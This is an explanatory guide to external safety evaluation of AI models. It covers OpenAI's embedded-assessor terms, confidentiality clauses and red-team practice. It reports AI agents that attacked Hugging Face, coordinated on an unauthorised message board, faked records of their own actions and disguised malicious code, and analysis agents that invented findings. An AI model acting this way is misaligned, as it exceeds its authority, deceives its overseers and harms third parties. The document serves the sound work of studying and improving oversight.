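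METR's assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's text, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR can set its own priorities within that run and study versions of the model, training records and monitoring data. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have only a preliminary agreement on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

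Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Helping a developer debug its training is useful, but it is a different service from telling the public whether the developer's safety claims are true.

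### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The November terms fall short of that promise, and Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

Some of the sharpest complaints were about limits on whom assessors can talk to. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. Assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

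Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the terms as a retreat. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to withdraw quietly. The three may have a grievance against the company, but they know how it handled earlier outside reviews.

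Mother Jones criticised OpenAI's power to approve assessors and choose whom they interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies. Mother Jones contrasted the terms with METR's own view, stated in October, that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Apollo had also argued for employee-equivalent access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), seven weeks before it announced its narrower pilot.

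OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, described the access as deep and aimed at the most important safety claims. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

How much the restrictions matter depends on what is being assessed. Transluce probably doesn't need access to Slack to judge whether a test for deception is well designed. Someone checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules would need it much more, because messages can show what staff did when a rule became inconvenient. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers that question. So the pilot can produce valuable research without fulfilling Altman's promise.

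Time matters as well as access. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that the three had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's terms for METR's investigation of its 2026 incidents look broader than OpenAI's, since they cover transcripts from other periods and let employees share confidential information. The initial term of eight weeks is also much longer than the six days on site at OpenAI, though neither is evidence of how long an investigation needs to be.

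Both sides must agree to extend the term. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but METR has no right to an extension. A stronger clause would let the evaluator extend the work once, by a fixed number of weeks, without the developer's consent.

Employees' permission to speak is just as important. The three researchers OpenAI fired had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, and according to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now hesitate to talk to assessors. An access agreement should therefore come with a written promise to staff that they won't be punished for answering an assessor's questions within the agreed rules.

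### What confidentiality should protect

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A report could reveal a jailbreak before engineers fix it, a step in making a toxin, a customer's messages or a valuable training method. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

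Some controls protect these secrets without restricting what an evaluator may conclude. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026, OpenAI had someone accompany their researchers on site. The researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

The publication terms were more restrictive. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions, so readers couldn't judge how much was missing. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams before publishing. A lawyer or security engineer can identify a trade secret, but a communications team usually works to protect the company's reputation.

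Apollo and Transluce have better terms, since both are allowed to explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce's terms still leave room for suppression, because OpenAI may ask it to redact "intellectual property and other non-public information", and almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Apollo's terms are safer here because an unfavourable finding alone isn't grounds for OpenAI to request a redaction.

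Transluce also can't publish results on internal-only models, though the board committee will see them. A company may use such a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. A time limit on the publication ban would protect a product launch without hiding findings permanently.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing a mistaken remark, but OpenAI could also block an accurate one that left no written evidence. Apollo may at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

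Testers who feel exploited may ignore the terms they agreed to. In November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put up a web page that let anyone make videos with it. The page sent requests through the artists' own access, not a stolen copy of the model. In an open letter, they complained that OpenAI was using artists for unpaid testing and publicity, and that they needed OpenAI's approval before sharing their videos. OpenAI suspended early access within about three hours. It said that taking part was voluntary and that artists had no obligation to give feedback.

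Paying testers and giving them more freedom to publish might have prevented the protest, though neither guarantees loyalty. Separate access keys with low usage limits would have reduced the damage and let OpenAI cut off one tester without suspending the rest.

A fair confidentiality clause lists the kinds of information it protects and gives the developer a fixed period, perhaps 20 business days, to request redactions and explain them. If the developer misses the deadline, the evaluator can publish everything except information hazards and personal data. Someone outside the product and communications teams settles disputes. The evaluator can always disclose that redactions exist and whether they change the conclusions. The clause should also let the evaluator warn the owner of a damaged system and report suspected crimes to the authorities, without asking the developer first.

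## Running the engagement and checking its quality

A contract defines what outside specialists may do, but staff still have to check whether the test machines work as agreed and whether the reported flaws are real. They have to do most of this during the engagement, because afterward access ends and people forget details.

In a hypothetical engagement, a company hires a firm for 15 working days to attack a pre-release assistant that can browse the web and send email. The firm's four testers, one of them a psychiatrist, look for harmful replies to users in distress and try to make the assistant run scams.

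| Working day | Step | What must exist before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Briefing | A statement of assumptions that both sides have signed |
| 1 | Acceptance check | An employee's record that the environment is closed |
| 2 | Trial run | A practice finding that staff have reproduced |
| 3 to 12 | Testing, with a daily review | A status for every finding: reproduced, rejected or disputed |
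| 13 and 14 | Retesting | A result for every fix |
| 15 | Closure | The report, the files and a list of open problems |

### The briefing

Internal staff and outside specialists first need to agree on what kind of work the engagement involves. OpenAI divides its external testing into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which experts try the model on real tasks from their field. An outside firm that expects to review methods will prepare differently from one that expects to look for ways to make the model fail.

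The internal staff and outside specialists then write a shared *statement of assumptions*. It lists what both believe to be true but could be wrong about, while the contract sets out permissions. Each assumption needs a check and a person to carry it out.

| Assumption | Check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot reach the real internet | Try several kinds of outside connection from the test machine | A core-team engineer |
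| The testers have the version that will launch next month | Compare the build number with the release record | The employee responsible for the release |
| Both sides mean the same thing by "harmful" | Grade the same ten transcripts separately, then compare | The lead tester and a core-team reviewer |
| Someone will answer the emergency number at night | Call it at night | The lead tester |

People often skip the third check. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. It separates whether the model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm, two questions that reviewers tend to mix. A model that writes an obviously absurd fake news story has complied, but nobody is likely to believe the story. The company in the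 example might count any attempt by the model to send a scam email as a successful attack, but count a reply to a distressed user only if it could plausibly make things worse.

### The acceptance check and the trial run

On day 1, a core-team engineer tries to get out of the test environment. A failed connection shows that the environment is blocking access only if the engineer's tool works, so the engineer also tries a connection that the rules allow, such as the one to the model's API. If that fails too, the tool is probably broken and the check is inconclusive. The engineer repeats the check whenever the supplier changes or rebuilds the environment. In the Irregular incidents, neither side had verified the network settings.

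The trial run takes a harmless task through every stage. Staff plant a fault they already understand. The testers, who don't know what it is, find it, write it up and send in the report. If the staff member who receives the report can't reproduce the fault, the reporting form needs work. The testers should also rehearse stopping a run. Someone announces a false alarm, and staff time how long the run takes to end.

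A trial should use realistic material and volumes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack, reports that OpenAI's cyber filters at first interfered with the investigators' analysis. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over three visits. Researchers in Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues' *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had a related problem, because red teamers have to generate and grade harmful content, which an outside company's API may restrict. Half a day of rehearsal can expose such limits before they use up paid testing time.

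### What makes a finding usable

Staff can act on a finding if it has five parts. The entries below are invented.

| Part | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Build 7.3, email filter on, tested on 12 May | Staff test a different build and see nothing |
| Full transcript | All 41 turns, with instructions, tool use and settings | The turn that made the attack work is missing |
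| Success rate | 6 of 20 attempts, each from a fresh start | Nobody can tell a reliable attack from a lucky one |
| Severity, with reasons | High: the assistant emailed a convincing fake invoice, and the attack needs no special skill | Staff can't tell which part of the rating they disagree with |
| Independent reproduction | An employee working only from the write-up succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts | The attack depends on something the tester forgot to mention |

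Repeated attempts matter because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Six successes in 20 attempts is a rate of 30%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. An attacker can also try more than once, and if each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

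Testers should decide in advance how many times to try an attack and report every attempt. Otherwise they may stop when the success rate looks impressive. They should also record how many other attacks they tried before finding one that worked, since an attack that took an hour to find is more worrying than one that took two weeks.

Staff also need to make enough attempts. If an attack's true success rate is 30%, an employee who tries it five times will fail every time in about 17% of cases, and might wrongly reject the finding. With 20 attempts, they would almost never fail every time.

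When software decides whether an attack succeeded, the finding must describe the software. Wan and colleagues used eight automated evaluators to score the same 1,040 responses to one type of attack. Measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. Llama-2 appeared more vulnerable than Llama-3 under one evaluator and less vulnerable under another, while a human reviewer saw little difference. Changing the cutoff on one evaluator's five-point scale lowered its measured success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

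Wan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the definition of harm, the instructions given to the judging model, the model's version and the cutoff. Their experiment used two old, small models, so the percentages can't be applied to current ones. The advice still holds because the problem comes from the scoring.

### The daily review and urgent findings

Testers and staff meet for half an hour each day to review new findings, merge duplicates, and check the testers' coverage against the plan. Staff aim to reproduce each finding within one working day, while the tester still remembers it and the same build is still running.

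Daily contact with staff can weaken the testers' independence. Staff may ask for better evidence or point out that an attack falls outside the scope, but they shouldn't tell testers to drop a promising line of attack because it is embarrassing. The lead tester logs every request to change direction, with the reason, and attaches the log to the report.

Testers need to report some problems before the meeting. If the assistant reaches a real system, they stop the run and call the emergency contact, as the contract requires. If a severe flaw also affects a released product, they report it the same day to an engineer with the authority to fix it. A tester who feels pressure to soften a rating needs a separate contact outside the product team.

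### Looking after the testers

The psychiatrist in the example will spend days reading replies to fictional suicidal users. This is a heavy workload even in research. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists each gave 2,880 ratings to chatbot responses, many of them about suicide, self-harm or psychosis.

Testers should know what the material contains before they accept the job, and be able to refuse a topic without losing pay. The company can limit the hours anyone spends on the worst material and let testers work in pairs. Blurring images and muting sound by default also helps. Counselling should be confidential, take place during paid time, and continue for some weeks after the engagement, because distress may appear late. As Gillespie and colleagues warn, unused counselling doesn't show that everyone is well. The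 supplier's freelancers need the same protection as its employees. These precautions come largely from similar jobs, such as content moderation, so the company should ask its testers whether they help.

Software can reduce how much people have to read. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, all eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and accepted 10. Someone who read only those 10 and the 112 responses they disagreed on would have read 12% of the material and seen at least 39 of the 48 responses that the human reviewer had labelled harmful. Most companies would run fewer than eight evaluators, and someone still has to sample the rejected responses in case every evaluator missed the same thing.

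### How good human red teaming is

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study, collected 38,961 attacks from crowdworkers, a small minority of whom wrote most of the attacks. A dataset like that reflects the habits of its busiest contributors. A company that pays for four testers should therefore ask for results by tester, because one person may have produced most of them.

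Later studies have looked more closely at the people who judge the responses. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), reviewers who rated harm reached an overall Krippendorff's alpha of 0.799. Alpha is a measure of agreement similar to kappa, but it can handle several raters and graded scales. Agreement varied widely by model, with an alpha of 0.818 for responses from GPT-4o and 0.534 for those from Claude Sonnet 3.5. Reviewers who agree on one model's output may therefore agree less on another's.

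Experts can disagree when rating the same responses. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study rated 360 responses on eight scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most over responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least over ADHD.

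Interviews showed that the psychiatrists applied different standards. One gave a high mark for professional boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly told the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the second rated 4 out of 5.

The study is small, and its correlations may make the disagreement look worse than it was. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses the same score for boundaries, so there was little variation to correlate. The paper is also inconsistent about its harm scales. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every scale, but in the results a high score means more harm. A rating form should state which end is worse. Still, the interviews suggest that the disagreement was not just carelessness.

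Reviewers without the right expertise can react to wording instead of content. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 100-point swings in harm ratings between differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Staff can test for this by hiding a few reworded duplicates among the transcripts and checking whether each pair gets the same rating. Companies have little official guidance on choosing reviewers, and the field has no agreed standard. Eight of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed used people to check results, but they chose them in different ways.

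### When an expert and staff disagree

Suppose the psychiatrist rates a reply as severe because it keeps a suicidal user talking without suggesting help, while a core-team reviewer rates it as minor because company policy forbids only encouraging self-harm. Averaging the ratings to "medium" would hide why they disagreed and reflect neither person's view.

When an outside psychiatrist and an internal reviewer disagree about a model's reply, they should first separate questions of fact from questions of policy. The psychiatrist is better placed to judge how the reply might affect a patient. The reviewer knows what the policy forbids and what else the product does, such as showing a helpline number next to the reply. This step often settles the dispute, because one of them was missing a fact.

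If the disagreement continues, a second psychiatrist who hasn't seen either rating reviews the full transcript. The second psychiatrist should come from a different clinical tradition if possible, since two experts with the same training may share an assumption. If the two psychiatrists also disagree, more opinions may not help, because how cautious the product should be is now a question of values. A named manager outside the launch team decides and writes down the reason. Until then, staff treat the finding as severe. The report includes every rating so that later readers can see the experts disagreed.

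The same method works for a chemist or a fraud investigator, and is easier to use when someone can test the facts. Wan and colleagues note that a reviewer who programs can judge whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Staff should therefore record what each reviewer could verify.

### How many transcripts to read

Testers report only what they notice, so staff also need to read transcripts that nobody reported. An agent may do something harmful while producing an ordinary result. Reading a random sample of transcripts is a good way to find common problems, but it will usually miss rare ones.

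Suppose a harmful event occurs in 1 of every 10,000 runs. The chance that one randomly chosen run is clean is 0.9999. The chance that all *n* chosen runs are clean is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

Chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.9999ⁿ

For 500 transcripts this gives 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%. To reach 95%, the chance of missing every event must fall to 0.05:

0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

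Reading 30,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, nearly three years of one person's work. The figure of 30,000 assumes that the reader recognises every harmful event. A reader who overlooks one in five would need to read about 37,000.

These numbers are close to real ones. Anthropic's first review in 2026 found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 500 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them.

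If staff find no harmful events in 500 random transcripts, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%. That rules out a common fault, but about 60 in every 10,000 runs could still be harmful.

When harmful events are rare, staff should choose which transcripts to read rather than sample them at random. Suppose 10,000 runs include one harmful run, and a scan of the network logs flags 200 runs, with a 90% chance that the harmful one is among them. Reading those 200 gives a 90% chance of catching it, compared with 2% for 200 random transcripts. But a scan can miss harmful runs, just as the agent Anthropic used to decide where to look missed an incident. Staff can test a scan by adding known harmful runs to the logs and counting how many it flags.

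### Estimating the faults nobody found

Biologists use *capture-recapture* to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch more. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of the population they caught the first time. A red team can apply the same method to faults, treating those found by staff as the first catch and those found by outside specialists as the second. The share of the specialists' findings that staff also found then indicates what share of all the faults staff found.

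Suppose staff find 30 faults, outsiders find 24, and 12 appear on both lists. Staff had already found 12 of the outsiders' 24 faults, or half. If the outsiders' list is a fair sample of all the faults, staff have found about half of those too. Their 30 faults therefore imply about 60 in total:

N = (30 × 24) ÷ 12 = 60

Together the two groups found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different faults, which leaves an estimated 18 unfound.

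Counts this small give a very rough estimate. With a standard correction for small samples, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 42 to 75, so anywhere from zero to more than 30 faults might remain. The estimate also depends on which faults staff treat as duplicates. If they decided that three more pairs were duplicates, the overlap would rise to 15, the estimate would fall to 48, and 9 faults would seem to remain.

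A bigger problem is that the two groups may miss the same faults, and the estimate covers only faults they had some chance of finding. Suppose the assistant has 100 faults, but 40 appear only in a language that nobody on either team speaks. Staff find 30 of the other 60, outsiders find 24, and the overlap is again 12. The formula still gives 60, although 58 faults remain unfound instead of 18.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever some faults are easier to find than others. Both groups find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total. Sharing a briefing, a tool or a list of past attacks has the same effect. The estimate of 18 is therefore probably a minimum.

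The formula can also give far too high a total. This happens if staff test email while outsiders test web browsing, because their lists will barely overlap. A company using this method should have both groups search the same part of the product for a few days without sharing findings.

### Six days on site at OpenAI

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The report on their behaviour by METR, an outside research group, is unusually useful for judging review quality because it describes how the results changed from one visit to the next.

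| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | No confident conclusions; the full message record arrived late on the last day |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | A better picture, but most of the agents' activity was still missing |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly complete data; investigators learned that agents had faked some records of their own actions |

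OpenAI originally planned only the first visit. If the investigation had ended there, the public report would have been based on a small selection of transcripts that OpenAI found by searching for signs of intrusion. The final set came from a simpler rule that outsiders could understand and check, a search for the message board's address.

The investigators also measured how much they were missing by taking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. They found the agent behind only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six, and a larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of that activity. With the final set of transcripts, an analysis agent traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. Any outside team with two separate records of the same events can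 run this check.

More data created another problem, because most transcripts were extremely long. The investigators relied on AI agents to read them, using about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Reading a thousand pages at two minutes each would take one person about 33 hours, without checking the analysis against the transcripts. The investigators ran 12 searches for particular behaviours across the full set, but didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them.

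The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

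An early search for deception missed all the faked records. A later search led the investigators to at least 96 cases, but they know it missed others.

This was harder to judge because the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. A model that doesn't classify a behaviour as wrong may both do it and fail to report it, which is a possible common-mode failure. Repeating part of the analysis with a different developer's model would reduce that risk, if the confidentiality terms allow it.

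METR thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the work would have been impossible in six days without AI. Both claims seem right. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. The main findings deserve more confidence than the anecdotes, because the investigators had tested how complete their data were. They added some anecdotes after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer check them against the transcripts. An outside team should therefore finish checking its examples before its access ends.

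Other outsiders don't fill these gaps. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, who validated key findings. But METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI drew partly on METR's work, and METR's data came from OpenAI, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks.

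### Retesting and closing the engagement

After engineers fix a flaw, staff repeat the original attack on the new build. The outside tester tries to get around the fix, because a filter may block the original wording but let a close variant through. Staff also check that the assistant still answers harmless requests of the same kind.

A few failed attempts at an attack don't show that a fix has worked. If the fix cut the fake-invoice attack's success rate from 30% to 10%, twenty new attempts would still all fail about 12% of the time, and the company would think the flaw was gone. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, staff need about 300 attempts that all fail. Software can run them, and a person should read any with doubtful results. Some fixes will take longer than the engagement, so the contract should reserve a day or two for the tester to come back.

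The final report lists every finding with its status and explains why staff rejected any of them. It also covers what the testers didn't reach, any faults in the test environment, and any runs that staff had to discard. A long list of fixed flaws doesn't prove that a system is safe, though readers can easily mistake it for proof. UK AISI describes independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses, and considers the science too young for such evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

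Outside evaluators who hope to be invited back can also soften their reports. An interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that evaluators have to stay on a company's "good side" because access is voluntary, and partly blamed short testing windows on this. METR admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after an incident, and that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

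The company in the example can limit this pressure by having the firm deliver a dated draft before anyone at the company comments on it. The firm then logs each change and who asked for it. Staff keep the draft, the log and the final version with the transcripts and test files they will reuse.

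## Moving knowledge from outside specialists to staff

At the end of an engagement, staff have the report, the transcripts and the test files, but they may still be unable to run the next test on their own. Much of what the specialists contributed was skill, which staff can acquire only by practising it.

| File the specialist hands over | Skill staff still have to practise |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of attacks | Choosing the next move when the model refuses |
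| Scoring rules | Judging an answer the rules didn't foresee, such as a biology protocol with an unusual shortcut |
| Code for the test environment | Telling a model that can't do a task from one held back by a broken tool |
| Threat models | Noticing that a new product feature makes an unlikely attack easy |

Evaluators use the term *elicitation* for drawing out a model's full ability. Someone testing a model's hacking skill has to write good instructions, give the model suitable tools and let it try again after a mistake. If they do this badly, the model gets a low score and looks safer than it is. A novice who reads the transcript sees the model fail and may not realize that a better tester would have got a different result.

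### Knowledge that people can't write down

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge people use but can't fully put into words. *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge* quotes the scientist Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell".

In *The TEA Set* (1974) and later work, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories copied a new kind of laser. He recalls in a *Physics Today* Q&A that people who worked only from written articles built devices that looked like lasers but didn't work. One electrical lead had to be short, so experienced builders made a metal frame to hold a heavy component close to the electrode. The circuit diagram didn't show this, so people working from it left the component on the bench. Collins also found that nobody succeeded when their help came from a go-between who had never built the laser. Staff should therefore learn from the tester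 who carried out an attack rather than from the supplier's account manager.

Specialist knowledge can take a long time to pass to others. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes this delay partly to missing tacit knowledge. Red teaming is easier to pass on than laboratory work because anyone can paste a working jailbreak into a model, but they won't learn from the pasted text how to find another jailbreak after engineers block that one.

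*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* argues that kits and other resources can't replace the skills biologists gain through trial and error or by working beside an expert. Someone who has never done the laboratory work may not know which missing step in a model's answer would stop a novice, and without that knowledge they can't judge how dangerous the answer is.

Not all unwritten knowledge is tacit. A specialist may have forgotten to record a setting or preferred to keep it private. Staff should ask about such gaps before planning any training, because practice won't reveal the missing setting.

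### Absorptive capacity

How much staff learn from a specialist depends on what they already know. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argue that this ability comes largely from prior knowledge of related subjects. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who knew no programming language.

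A red team can fail to recognise, understand or use what a specialist tells it. A team with no biologist may not recognise that a specialist's passing remark about growing a microbe was the most important part of the session. It may recognise that the remark matters but not understand it, or understand it but have nobody free to build a test. A company that wants its staff to learn from outside biologists should first teach the staff basic biology or hire one biologist.

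Brief exposure to a specialist's methods teaches staff little. Cohen and Levinthal cite research suggesting that people who stop practising one type of problem before they can solve it reliably carry little over to the next type. Staff would probably learn more from two days on one kind of attack than from two days spread across eight.

Many firms rely on a "gatekeeper", an employee who follows outside work and explains it to colleagues. This works less well when technology changes quickly and nobody knows who will need the information. Colleagues also need enough background to understand the explanation. Two or three employees, including an engineer who will fix the faults, should therefore work with the specialist.

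Hiring the specialist only partly replaces teaching staff, because new employees need time to learn the firm's routines. Waiting is also risky, because a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer recognise what it is missing, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout".

Staff can also become too much like the specialists who train them. People with the same expertise communicate easily but may ignore ideas from elsewhere. A core team that learned everything from one supplier would tend to look for faults in the same places as that supplier and miss the same ones.

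Cohen and Levinthal wrote about research and development in commercial firms, so their theory applies to red teams only by analogy. More direct evidence comes from consultants who install enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, the software companies use to manage accounts, stock and orders. These consultants' clients also expect to work without them afterwards.

A study of 96 enterprise resource planning (ERP) projects, which matched consultants' answers with clients', linked knowledge transfer to the knowledge itself, people's motivation and how well they communicated. *Improving enterprise resource planning (ERP) fit to organizational process through knowledge transfer* reports that the learner's ability to absorb knowledge and the consultant's competence both help transfer. Gable, Broadbent and colleagues write in *The IT Consulting Process Through a Knowledge Management Lens* that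 transfer also depends on the client's understanding and involvement. A company that gets involved only at the final presentation is therefore likely to learn little.

Small firms may find it hardest to move knowledge from outside specialists to staff. *Absorptive Capacity and ERP Implementation in Indian Medium-Sized Firms* concludes from nine case studies that firms without the knowledge can't simply get it from outside and have to develop ways of learning internally. Adisa and Rose point out in *The Mediating Role of Absorptive Capacity in Knowledge Transfer* that small and medium-sized firms often have unusual business processes, which makes it harder for consultants and users to understand each other.

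These findings agree, but surveys and case studies can't easily show that a client's knowledge caused the transfer, because better-run companies may have both more knowledgeable staff and better consultants. AI models also change faster than ERP systems, so what staff learn about red teaming will probably go out of date sooner.

### Six methods, from cheapest to dearest

The costs below are illustrative, at the same daily rates as before: $5,000 for a specialist and $1,800 for an employee.

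| Method | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated findings | One specialist day to annotate 20 findings, and one staff day to study them | $6,800 |
| Recorded sessions | One specialist day and three staff days | $10,400 |
| Paired testing | Two employees for three days, plus one specialist day lost to slower work | $15,800 |
| Joint replay | Two specialists and four employees for two days | $34,400 |
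| Secondment | One employee at the supplier for 60 working days | $108,000 |
| Repeat test led by staff | Four employees for 15 days, and three specialist days to review their work | $123,000 |

In an annotated finding, the specialist notes beside each move in the transcript what they expected, why they changed course, and what they had already tried without success. An ordinary finding leaves out most of this because engineers don't need it to fix the fault. The specialist should write the notes on the same day, because they may later remember a lucky guess as something they planned.

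A recording of a specialist working and thinking aloud captures habits that the specialist wouldn't think to mention, such as rereading a refusal for hints about which filter caused it. Recordings also help staff who join later, but viewers can't ask questions or get feedback on their own attempts.

In paired testing, an employee and the specialist attack the model together. The employee should do the typing for at least half the time, because it is easy to watch an expert work without learning much. The specialist finds fewer faults while pairing, so the contract shouldn't pay per finding.

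Secondment places an employee at the supplier, or a specialist with the core team, for weeks or months. Cohen and Levinthal describe Japanese firms that moved research staff into marketing and manufacturing, often for several years, and take this as a sign that broad knowledge can't be superficial. For a red team, the risks are that an employee at a supplier may see other clients' secrets and that the supplier may offer them a job.

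In a repeat test, staff plan and run the whole engagement, and the specialist only reviews the result. This is the most expensive of the six methods, but most of the money pays for a test the company needed anyway. It is also the only method in which staff have to decide what to test.

A company would rarely use all six. For a rare biology test, annotated findings and a replay may be enough. For attacks that staff will repeat at every release, paired testing followed by a staff-led test is a better use of money.

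### The joint replay in European banking

The ECB adopted the TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming) framework for DORA's compulsory tests of significant banks, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The current text dates from January 2025.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) has a detailed closing stage in which the testers teach the bank's defenders.

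| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| End of the attack | The bank tells its defenders that a test took place |
| Four weeks later | Testers report the attack paths that succeeded and failed, the causes and suggested fixes |
| Ten weeks after the attack | Defenders match what they detected to the testers' actions and give their own analysis of the causes |
| Also ten weeks after the attack | Both teams replay the attack, then hold a further joint exercise |
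| Eight weeks after the authority finishes assessing both reports | The bank delivers a summary and a plan for fixing the weaknesses |

During the replay, the two teams go through the attack step by step, using a timeline from their reports. They discuss possible fixes and what the testers could have achieved with more time and resources. The replay requires testers to log all their actions during the attack.

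The joint exercise that follows is called *purple teaming* because it combines the red team of attackers with the blue team of defenders. It can be a tabletop discussion or a practical session. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes testers repeating an attack one step at a time while defenders report what they see. If the attack is missing from the logs, the bank needs better logging. If it was logged but nobody detected it, the bank needs better detection, and if an alarm went off but staff handled it badly, they need training. The bank's own red team may also attend or take part.

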